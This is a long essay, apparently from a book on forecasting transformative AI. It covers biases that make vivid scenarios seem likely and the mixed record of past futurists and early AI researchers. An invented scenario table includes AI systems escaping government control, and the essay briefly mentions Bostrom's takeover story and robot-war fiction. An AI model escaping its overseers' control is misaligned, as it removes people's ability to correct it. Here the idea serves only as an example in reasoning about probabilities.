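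Judging the case for transformative AI takes some willingness to suspend disbelief. A reader who stops at the words "digital people" never finds out what the claim implies or depends on. Readers can explore a claim's implications without believing it, and believing it requires evidence. But psychologists have found since the 1970s that imagining an event tends to make it seem more probable, even to people who have learned nothing new about it.

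### Why detail persuades

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The first group's answers averaged 0.14% and the second's 0.47%.

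These averages can't both be right, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The conjunction rule of probability theory is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Breaking this rule is called the conjunction fallacy. An invasion of Poland would be a good reason to suspend diplomatic relations, so the version that includes it makes a better story, and people seem to judge the story instead of counting the ways the prediction could fail. Yudkowsky (2006) uses this result in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* to warn people who forecast the distant future.

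Students made the same mistake with money at stake. They could win $25 if the colour sequence they chose came up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Of the 125 students, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one and so can't come up without it.

One reasonable objection to reading too much into this comes from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argued that many such errors disappear when people answer in frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for that approach but much less for the attempt to discredit the original findings. Wording does matter. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's own tests, about heart attacks and age, the share of people who broke the rule fell from 65% to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead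 of percentages. A reader can use the same method by asking in how many of 100 possible futures a story comes true.

The other objection is that the mention of Poland was a useful reminder to the second group in Istanbul. Someone who hadn't thought of Poland could reasonably raise their probability of a diplomatic break after reading the question. In that case, the 0.14% was too low because the first group hadn't considered Poland, and the 0.47% may have been about right. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

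Stories about AI invite the same mistake. The table lists the steps of an invented story with a plot and a date, like the scenario AI 2027. The probabilities are also invented, and each assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability, given the steps before | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI systems can do nearly all scientific research | 50% | 50% |
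| One company gets there at least a year before anyone else | 40% | 20% |
| It uses the systems mainly to build better AI | 50% | 10% |
| The government takes over the company | 30% | 3% |
| The systems escape the government's control | 20% | 0.6% |

The story becomes more gripping with each row, while its probability falls from 50% to 0.6%. A reader who accepts these numbers but finishes the story thinking "maybe 10%" has given the whole story the probability of its first three steps.

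Using the 0.6% as evidence against transformative AI would be just as wrong. Karnofsky's forecast requires only something like the first row to happen by 2100, so on these numbers its probability is at least 50%. If every story with that beginning were as probable as this one, there would be about 83 of them, and the forecast would also come true in the other 82. Critics who refute the fourth step of a scenario rule out only that story, though they often believe they have weakened the forecast.

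Yudkowsky adds that detail can make reassurance too convincing. His example is a story in which a United Nations commission develops a dangerous technology first and stops it spreading until somebody has built a complete defence. Each detail makes the plan sound better thought out, even though it adds another thing that has to go right. The same is true of a detailed story in which AI settles into a useful and unremarkable industry.

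He also describes an experiment with business students about to travel to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $7.44 for terrorism insurance that covered the whole trip, $13.90 if it covered only the flights there and back, and $17.19 if it covered only the flight home. They offered more for policies that covered less, presumably because a bomb on a particular flight is easier to picture than terrorism in general.

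### Imagining the same thing again

The forecasters in Istanbul may have learned something from the question, but American students in 1976 would already have known that either main candidate could win that year's presidential election. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than the others did.

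In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious postseason match. Their predictions of the team's record didn't change, so the effect isn't automatic. Some students in both experiments also had to explain the imagined result, but explaining it had no additional effect. Carroll concluded that people use the availability heuristic, judging how probable something is by how easily it comes to mind.

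People who follow AI imagine its future repeatedly. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested whether repetition affects how plausible an imagined event seems. Each of 30 students listed familiar people, places and objects, which the researchers combined at random into 90 prompts. For each prompt, the students imagined a positive, negative or neutral event set in the next five years. They imagined some events once and others four times, and on the final day they rated how plausible each was from 1 to 5.

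| Type of event | Plausibility after imagining it once that day | After four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The rise for neutral events was small enough to be due to chance. For emotional events, the students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report the largest rises in excitement, ease and detail, although Szpunar and Schacter had told them not to add details.

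Afterwards, half of the students estimated what their next five years would be like. They expected 18% of their experiences to be negative and 44% neutral. Their first ratings reflected that difference, but after four rehearsals their ratings no longer did.

These were small shifts in judgements about meeting friends, and plausibility isn't the same as probability, so they don't show that imagining the future in AI stories doubles a reader's credence in it. But that future is either wonderful or terrible, and people who work on the subject or enjoy films about it have imagined it far more than four times.

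Absorption in a story also seems to affect judgement. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock found in 2000 that readers more absorbed in a story about a murder held beliefs closer to those the story implied, and noticed fewer false notes in it. Telling readers that the story was fiction did little to prevent this, so a label saying "this is only a scenario" may protect readers less than its author hopes.

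### Splitting the future into cases

Writers can also raise the probability readers give to a general possibility by dividing it into specific ones. To explain this, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. "Death from an accident" covers the same cases as "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident", but the longer description tends to get a higher probability.

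Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on doctors. They had 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes would happen, so the averages should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 164%.

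The problem disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Of 149 medical students in Toronto, half estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay and half estimated his chance of dying during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. This is a good reason to ask first whether transformative AI will arrive by 2100 or not. Someone who instead estimates its chance of arriving in the 2030s, then in the 2040s, and so on, will probably get too high a total.

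People judge a possibility less likely when its alternatives are listed separately. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors at Stanford the same description of a young woman with abdominal pain. When the form listed gastroenteritis, one other diagnosis and "none of the above", the doctors gave gastroenteritis a 31% probability and "none of the above" 50%. When the form listed three more diagnoses, those three and "none of the above" received a combined 69%, and gastroenteritis fell to 16%.

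An enthusiast can therefore lead readers to overestimate the probability of transformative AI without writing anything false, by listing six routes to it and mentioning in one line that progress might stall. A sceptic can lead them to underestimate it, also without writing anything false, by listing wars, bans, chip shortages and six technical obstacles.

Scenario consultants ask their clients to imagine a wide range of futures as a cure for overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, who spent decades testing experts' political predictions, found that this exercise can lead people to overestimate probabilities. According to Econlib (2006), he tried it on experts, using scenarios about the Japanese economy and the break-up of Canada. Their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

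The experts also became less accurate, because they gave higher probabilities to things that didn't happen. That was partly luck, since Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, but the 158% would have been a mistake whichever way they had voted.

The effect was worst among "foxes", Tetlock's name for open-minded experts who draw on many ideas, when they were working in their own specialty. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, dismissed the odd possibilities and did better. Foxes are usually the better forecasters, so this finding suggests that open-mindedness can sometimes harm judgement.

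If someone's probabilities for a complete set of futures add up to 158%, dividing each by 1.58 brings the total back to 100% and turns 40% into about 25%. But this assumes that imagining the futures inflated every probability equally, and the probability of the most vivid one probably needs a larger reduction.

### Films and novels as precedents

People sometimes cite fiction as though it had happened. One person says that AI will turn on us as it did in *The Terminator*, and another replies with a film in which the robots were friendly. Yudkowsky calls this generalising from fictional evidence. A screenwriter chooses an ending because it works on screen, so the ending is about equally likely whether or not real AI would behave that way, and it should not change the reader's credence.

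A novelist similarly argues in Scientific American's *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future* that science fiction writers are guessing, and that readers need the whole spread of guesses to get anything useful. The novelist says that futurists charge $10,000 for one guess and tell the client to change the business plan, while a $10 science fiction book offers something that could happen.

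The novelist goes on to read predictions of the singularity as a metaphor for the fear that science and technology have escaped human control. That is a poor way to assess a forecast, though it may be a good way to read a novel. The anxieties of the people who raise the matter don't affect whether machines will be doing nearly all scientific research in 2100.

Fiction can still suggest something to look into, as Wells's novel did for Szilard.

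### Changes that nobody can picture

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues asked people to imagine catching an illness. Trying to imagine it made the illness seem more likely when the symptoms were easy to picture, such as headaches, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver.

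This could distort views of AI in both directions. Films have made a war against robots easy for almost anyone to picture, but hardly anyone can picture an economy that doubles every year, and the gradual automation of laboratory work isn't dramatic enough for a film. A reader who judges how likely a scenario is by how easy it is to imagine will overrate the war and underrate the automation of laboratory work, which is much closer to what Karnofsky forecasts.

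Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual, which leads people to underestimate disasters or dismiss warnings of them. Yudkowsky describes research on flood plains, where people refuse flood insurance even when the government subsidises it heavily. They treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that could happen. Dams can increase the average yearly damage, because they stop the small floods, people feel safe and take fewer precautions, and the rare large flood then does far more damage.

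Two centuries of steady economic growth may have a similar effect on people who think about 2100. The comparison is imperfect because hydrologists have records of large floods on other rivers, while nobody has a record of other civilisations inventing AI. It supports only the modest conclusion that failing to picture a change is hardly any evidence against it. Someone in 1750 would have failed to picture the world of 1900, just as they would have failed to picture many worlds that never came about.

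Imagining an outcome can even improve judgement when combined with facts. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes research in which people judged the risk of a virus more accurately after imagining the consequences of catching it and receiving facts about the risk. Psychologists could check those judgements against real infection data, but nobody has such data for transformative AI.

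### Who gains from the stories

Some critics think stories about AI spread because they are useful to the people who tell them. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that technology companies have used the legacy of science fiction to build a culture of overpromising, with institutes close to the industry helping spread the speculation and journalists sensationalising it. Grba thinks frightening stories serve the companies as well as hopeful ones do, because both make the product sound immensely powerful. Grba also thinks the stories distract from harm that AI systems already do.

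If a company would tell investors that its technology will transform the world whether or not it believed this, its claim is very little evidence that the technology will. Karnofsky's financial stake in Anthropic is a reason to give somewhat less weight to what he says now, but he made his forecast several years before he joined the company.

Grba also notes that science fiction has inspired several generations of engineers. It may have made certain ideas attractive to them regardless of merit. If so, agreement among researchers who grew up on the same novels is weaker evidence than it seems.

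But a motive for telling a story doesn't make it false. The motive is a reason to discount the teller's word, but much less of a reason to discount claims that outsiders can check, such as whether an AI system can do a given task. People who dismiss the stories can have motives too. For example, a company that wants to avoid regulation might prefer everyone to think of its product as ordinary software.

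Grba's stronger objections are about the technology. One is that human intelligence may depend on biology in ways that no computer program can copy. If so, that counts against the whole forecast, at least for AI that works as people do. Another is that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a superintelligent machine might take over the world without explaining how anyone would build one. This counts mainly against a particular story about what happens after transformative AI arrives.

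### Putting a price on each claim

A reader can benefit from imagining a future, and avoid most of the harm to their judgement, by estimating its likelihood separately. They can write down how likely they think the main claim is before reading the story, then suspend disbelief completely and follow the consequences as far as they go.

The next step is to list the claims that must be true for the story to happen. One example is a story in which, by 2080, software that does research has sped up science so much that the economy doubles every year, and most people are digital.

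| Claim the story depends on | What would count as evidence | Does transformative AI depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all scientific research by 2080 | What AI systems can do, and how quickly that changes | Largely, though it could come as late as 2100, or in another form |
| Chips and electricity are cheap enough to run vast numbers of copies | Costs and physical limits | Partly, since fewer copies might be enough |
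| Experiments, factories and laws don't slow growth much | Economic research on slow tasks | No, because much slower growth could still transform the world |
| Minds made of software can be conscious | Philosophy and the study of the brain | No |

The reader now stops suspending disbelief and, for each claim, decides what they would pay for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. They preferably do this on another day, without the story in front of them. It helps to ask someone who hasn't read the story to do the same. Each price assumes that the claims above it are true, so the reader can price the whole story by multiplying the prices as fractions of $100. To price transformative AI alone, they can leave out the last two rows.

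Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, so the reasons AI might fall short should get as much space as the ways it might succeed. Some evidence suggests that habits like these can be taught. Collins's *Better forecasting* describes a tournament in which forecasters received less than an hour of training a year, either in probability or in developing scenarios. Collins calls this a rare case of training against bias that worked. The scenario training taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. However, the tournament's questions had much nearer deadlines than 2100.

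If the reader's credence changed after reading the story, they should be able to name what they learned. Moving from 20% to 35% changes the odds from 1:4 to about 1:1.9, which requires a Bayes factor of a little over 2. The reader might justify that with a fact about the cost of computing, but not with a well-drawn character.

The exercise is worth repeating with a story in which 2100 is ordinary. That story also depends on claims, for example that AI systems will remain unable to take over research this century, or that people will stop them from doing so. A reader who would pay $30 for a ticket on transformative AI arriving and $90 for a ticket on it not arriving would spend $120 on a pair that pays $100 in total, so they have to lower at least one of the prices.

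## How well past long-range predictions did

Predictions about 2100 can't be checked yet, but the deadlines for many older predictions have passed. The economist Tyler Cowen asks how good past thinkers were at predicting the future, and warns against picking only those who became famous for being right. People who have checked report that anywhere from 3% to 76% of a forecaster's checkable predictions came true. The results vary so much largely because the checkers chose different predictions and defined success differently.

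### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky wanted to test people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for predicting it correctly. He commissioned Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century.

Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes how Arb scored the predictions. Arb ignored the fiction and collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's non-fiction. Its scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1, for something people already knew, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to support it. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the author's average time horizon. The table covers predictions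 for at least 30 years ahead and leaves out those marked ambiguous.

| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works. He also predicted that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read passages from books. But he expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road, and visitors to watch ballet inside a transparent cube at a 2014 World's Fair, which was never held.

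Clarke predicted in 1964 that people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were, and do business from Bali as easily as from London. In 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein correctly predicted that nobody would have invented time travel. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered the disease.

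Karnofsky calls the three writers collectively "mediocre" as forecasters, but not hopeless. Leech, one of the Arb researchers, similarly says in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022) that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either."

The difficulty ratings may be unreliable. Asimov's and Clarke's difficult predictions did slightly better than their easy ones, though difficult predictions should fail more often. That could be luck, since the numbers are small, or scorers who know what happened may find it hard to judge how surprising a prediction was at the time.

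### A much harsher count

A former Google engineer did a similar exercise and found far lower accuracy. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and marked their predictions strictly as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who argues that technological progress keeps accelerating, got 4 out of 59 right, or 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% right in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that the engineer read. Patrick Dixon, who writes about the future for business readers, did best with 10%. Several other futurists' predictions were too vague to mark.

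Many of these futurists extended a trend without understanding what drove it. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He said it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but in the United States it was rising by only about 0.2 years. Dixon correctly saw that phone lines were getting cheaper, and concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

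The engineer then looked at people who had done better. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his 2004 predictions about computing right, and Microsoft executives wrote memos in the 1990s that predicted much of the internet's development. He concluded that accurate predictors had deep knowledge of their field and studied their own mistakes, while the futurists knew their subjects only superficially.

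This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. He chose the successful predictors from memory, because they had been successful, and most of their predictions looked only five or ten years ahead. Steve Ballmer also had deep knowledge, since he ran Microsoft, but he wrongly said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

### Why the two counts disagree

The treatment of near misses explains only part of the gap. Arb grouped near misses with ambiguous predictions, and Karnofsky's percentages exclude both. The engineer objects that a near miss is still a miss. Counting near misses and ambiguous predictions as misses lowers Asimov from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40% and Heinlein from 32% to 28%, but all three remain far above Kurzweil's 7%.

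Vagueness probably matters more. Arb gave full marks to a statement that computers "may well" come to foster human creativity, which would have been true whatever happened. It did the same for a prediction that pollution's consequences would become more apparent. The engineer refused to score either type of statement. Most safe statements about existing trends come true, so leaving them out lowers a hit rate.

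The two projects also chose different kinds of people. Wikipedia's futurists became well known by making bold predictions, whereas Asimov and his colleagues were known for their novels and made many of their predictions in passing. The time horizon can't explain the gap, since the novelists were looking further ahead.

Two markers using the same rubric can score the same prediction differently. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model score an Asimov article with Arb's rubric. The model agreed with Arb on seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

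### Kurzweil's marks from himself and from others

By his own count, Ray Kurzweil got 127 of 147 predictions right, or 86%. Stuart Armstrong, who studies predictions about AI, asked volunteers to check the ones Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009. The volunteers disagreed, but *Assessing Kurzweil* concludes that he can't claim more than 50% accuracy. In the harshest assessment, 30% of the predictions were true and 57% were false. Armstrong still considered him an acceptable forecaster, because such specific predictions would rarely come true by chance.

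Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 did much worse. Of the verdicts from Armstrong's 34 volunteers, 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false", and the rest were undecided. One failed prediction was that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images good enough to make people think the caller was in the room.

Karnofsky rates this record between "mediocre" and "fine". The engineer accuses him of rounding up in two ways. Karnofsky groups "weakly true" with "true", although a weakly true prediction is false as written. He also treats percentages of all the volunteers' verdicts as percentages of predictions, although volunteers could skip any prediction. Armstrong published the average verdict on each prediction, from 1 (true) to 5 (false), in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*. According to the engineer, only 3 of the 105 averages round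 to "true".

The objection to adding up verdicts is sound, but averaging the verdicts on each prediction is too harsh. If 28 volunteers call a prediction true (scored 1) and 6 call it false (scored 5), the average is (28 × 1 + 6 × 5)/34 = 1.7, which rounds to "weakly true" even though more than four in five called it true. Probably between 3% and 24% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 came true, which is poor even at the top of that range.

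Karnofsky argues that the people forecasting transformative AI should do better than the novelists, who were guessing off the cuff, because they spent thousands of hours on the question, weighed counterarguments, trained themselves in calibration and stated probabilities. The engineer's broader objection is that a probability adds nothing if it rests on a made-up number. He points out that Cotra's model gives anything from a 34% to an 88% chance of transformative AI by 2100, depending on how much cheaper computation becomes, and that she was not an expert on computer hardware.

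The effort was surely worth something, but nobody knows how much. It didn't save Cotra from underestimating how fast algorithms would improve.

### Right about half the time and sure of nearly everything

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had a panel assess the list, and it judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. Karnofsky puts the figure at about 45%.

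Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reviewed Albright's results. He takes Kahn and Wiener to have been 90–95% confident, which makes them grossly overconfident. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, shows what this cost them. It is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, averaged over all the predictions. Lower is better. At 95% confidence and a 45% hit rate, Kahn and Wiener's score is:

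0.45 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.50

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% to every item would have scored 0.25.

Karnofsky instead thinks past futurists could make interesting predictions with a 40–50% chance of coming true, and looked foolish because they presented them as near certainties. This is a fair defence of forecasts with honest probabilities, but it also gives readers reason to doubt a futurist's stated confidence. The record of *The Year 2000* suggests that when someone who has never checked their own record calls an event 95% likely, the real chance is closer to 50%.

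About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in all other fields. Albright suggests that by 1967 computing already had long trends of rising capability and falling cost that forecasters could extend. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) gives Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, as a possible example of a successful long-term forecast, because it described the industry well for nearly fifty years.

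Forecasts of transformative AI have some of this advantage because they also rely on trends in computing. But using a trend in the cost of computation to predict machines that can do science also requires an assumption about how much computation such machines need, and in 1967 there was no comparable trend to support that assumption.

### What counts as success

Military forecasts have the best published record. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 predictions from the 1990s about ground warfare in 2020. Ten senior Army scientists scored the predictions from 0 (false) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten of them rating each one. The average score was 0.76. Predictions about information technology averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and armour.

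Another study, by Fye and colleagues in 2013, found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter ones. Its results differ so much from Kott and Perconti's partly because the two studies defined success differently. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 would succeed only if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti asked only whether the technology existed anywhere in the world by 2020, and a tested prototype was enough, even if no army had bought it.

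Several other factors inflate the military forecasters' apparent accuracy. Kott and Perconti removed predictions that were too vague to score, and some of the forecasters worked for the institutions that would decide what to build. The list also includes opposite predictions. One source said laser weapons would not be available on aircraft, while others said an airborne laser would be able to destroy enemy aircraft, so someone was bound to be at least roughly right.

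Kott and Perconti say the most serious limitation of their study is that it didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted. Every hit rate has this limitation, so a futurist who correctly predicts ten small inventions but misses the internet still scores 100%.

A prediction of transformative AI by 2100 is more like the ones Kott and Perconti scored, because it has a deadline and counts as correct if the technology arrives early. A prediction that it will arrive in the 2030s is more like the ones Fye scored, and deserves much less trust. But Kott and Perconti's 76% can't be used as the probability of transformative AI, because a laser-guided shell is a much smaller step from existing technology than transformative AI is.

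### Tetlock's twenty-five years

Tetlock once wrote that nobody had shown any ability to make political or economic forecasts ten years ahead, apart from obvious predictions and lucky guesses. Some of his own old data later allowed a small test. In 1988 and 1997 he had asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely various borders were to change over the same periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, after the last deadline had passed in 2022.

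The table gives average Brier scores. For comparison, it includes the score for always predicting that nothing will change.

| Question | Forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| | Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| | "No change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Border changes | Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| | Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
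| | "No change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat the generalists. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons.

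Part of the decline comes from having more border changes to predict over 25 years than over 5. At 5 years, the forecasters' errors on borders were about 60% as large as the errors from always predicting "no change". At 25 years they were about 65% as large, so the forecasters' advantage over that simple rule hardly shrank, which contradicts the idea that all foresight disappears within a decade.

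However, Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading much into the study. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The nuclear results depend on just three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also chose slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, which they admit was "loading the methodological dice". Transformative AI would be a sudden and unprecedented change, so these results apply to it only loosely.

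Most of the forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance of happening in the first five years underestimated its chance over longer periods, assuming a constant risk. An event with a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period has a 41% chance of happening within 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). The risk may not stay constant for AI, but people who give transformative AI a fair chance in the next decade and hardly more by 2100 may be making the same mistake.

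The answers about nuclear war are closer to the case of AI because they concern a rare and enormous event. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022 at 11% on average, and the others put it at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If there had been a nuclear war before 2007, the specialists' average score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A good record through a quiet period is therefore weak evidence of who is right about the chance of an upheaval.

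### Why old forecasts are hard to mark

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser concluded that the historical record provides little evidence of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, without explaining whether a machine that could only play chess would count. Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources for the actual number disagreed, and one of them counted from age 15.

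Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so a 50% hit rate could reflect good calibration or, if they were 90% confident, severe overconfidence. Many had little reason to try hard because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Researchers usually couldn't tell why one method did better than another because nobody had run a controlled comparison. Muehlhauser was also unsure how far any of this applied to his own foundation's forecasts, which were about different things and came from people with different training.

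Muehlhauser commissioned a bigger study to avoid some of these problems. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) set out to check at least 400 old forecasts. But the study treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a certain year, which led to odd verdicts, and Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody knows how difficult the predictions were. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning 23 out of 23 bets, mostly against people who expected something dramatic. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but someone using his method would never predict a major change until it was almost certain.

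To learn something from a prediction, a reader has to know how often events of that type happen anyway. The prediction's Bayes factor is the odds of the event given the forecaster's prediction, divided by the odds without it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Forecaster's hit rate | How often such events happen anyway | Bayes factor of a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 |
| 45% | 60% | 0.55 |
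| 45% | 10% | 7.4 |
| 7% | 1% | 7.5 |

The first forecaster is nearly always right, but we learn nothing from their predictions. A prediction from the second forecaster should lower our estimate of the event's probability. In the last two rows, the forecaster who is right 7% of the time is as informative as the one who is right 45% of the time, because the less accurate forecaster predicts much less likely events.

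The engineer found that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly dull, such as continued economic growth and wider use of hearing implants, and that his bold predictions failed. Kurzweil's admirers say that a few hits are impressive when the predictions are so bold, which would be a good defence if the hits had been among the bold predictions.

### The first promises about AI

AI researchers have their own history of failed predictions. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop proposed that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written one of the first AI programs, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973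 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that the field had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain cut most of its funding for AI research.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked this optimism since 1965. He argued that researchers were wrong to treat success on small, tidy problems as the first step towards general intelligence. He thought people understand a situation through a sense of what matters in it, and that nobody could write that sense down as rules for a machine to follow.

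*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the Dartmouth proposal and Dreyfus's critique among its five case studies. Armstrong and his coauthors conclude that expert predictions of when AI would arrive have been poor and overconfident. The people at Dartmouth knew more about the subject than almost anyone alive, but that wasn't enough to make their forecast accurate.

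Dreyfus was right about the programs of his time. His argument was much weaker as a claim about the limits of all machines, because he objected to rules written by programmers, and today's language models learn from examples instead. *Futurism's Track Record*, a short post by Muehlhauser, adds that very few leading intellectuals in 1955 thought human-level AI was feasible, and that the share who do has grown ever since.

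The failed AI predictions of 1956 to 1973 are a good reason to distrust AI researchers who announce a date. If researchers would be optimistic whether or not success was near, their optimism is almost no evidence that it is near (a Bayes factor of about 1). But the failed predictions give little reason to lower the probability of transformative AI by 2100 below Davidson's starting estimate of about 20%. That estimate already accounts for every year since 1956 in which nobody built human-level AI, so lowering it because Simon was wrong in 1965 would count those years twice.

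The size of the errors matters too. Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, about forty years later. If Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do all human work within twenty years was also off by a factor of four, the date would be 2045. One chess match is no basis for a forecast, but it illustrates that a prediction can be far too early and still come true within the century.

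### Feasibility, dates and social effects

Muehlhauser read many old predictions, and his impression is that futurists were far better at predicting what technology would make possible than when. Leading opinion of the day nearly always underestimated what would be feasible. Futurists did better, provided they respected known physics, but they tended to expect things too soon. They showed little ability to predict a technology's long-term social effects or which inventions would sell.

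He presents this as an impression and says a systematic survey would be better. Arb's data gives it some support. Across the three novelists, 51% of predictions about what technology could do came true (110 of 216), compared with 35% of predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture (61 of 173). Kurzweil expected translating telephones early in the 2000s, but they hardly worked in 2010 and are ordinary now.

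Pessimists have been no better at predicting social effects. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He later changed the text to "1970s and 1980s", but starvation on that scale did not happen.

The claim that transformative AI is possible is therefore the kind that futurists have judged most accurately. The claim that it will arrive by 2100 also depends on timing, and futurists usually expect things too soon, but 2100 is late enough to leave room for that error. If a forecaster in 2021 gave 2060 as the central date and the wait turned out to be twice as long, transformative AI would still arrive in 2099.

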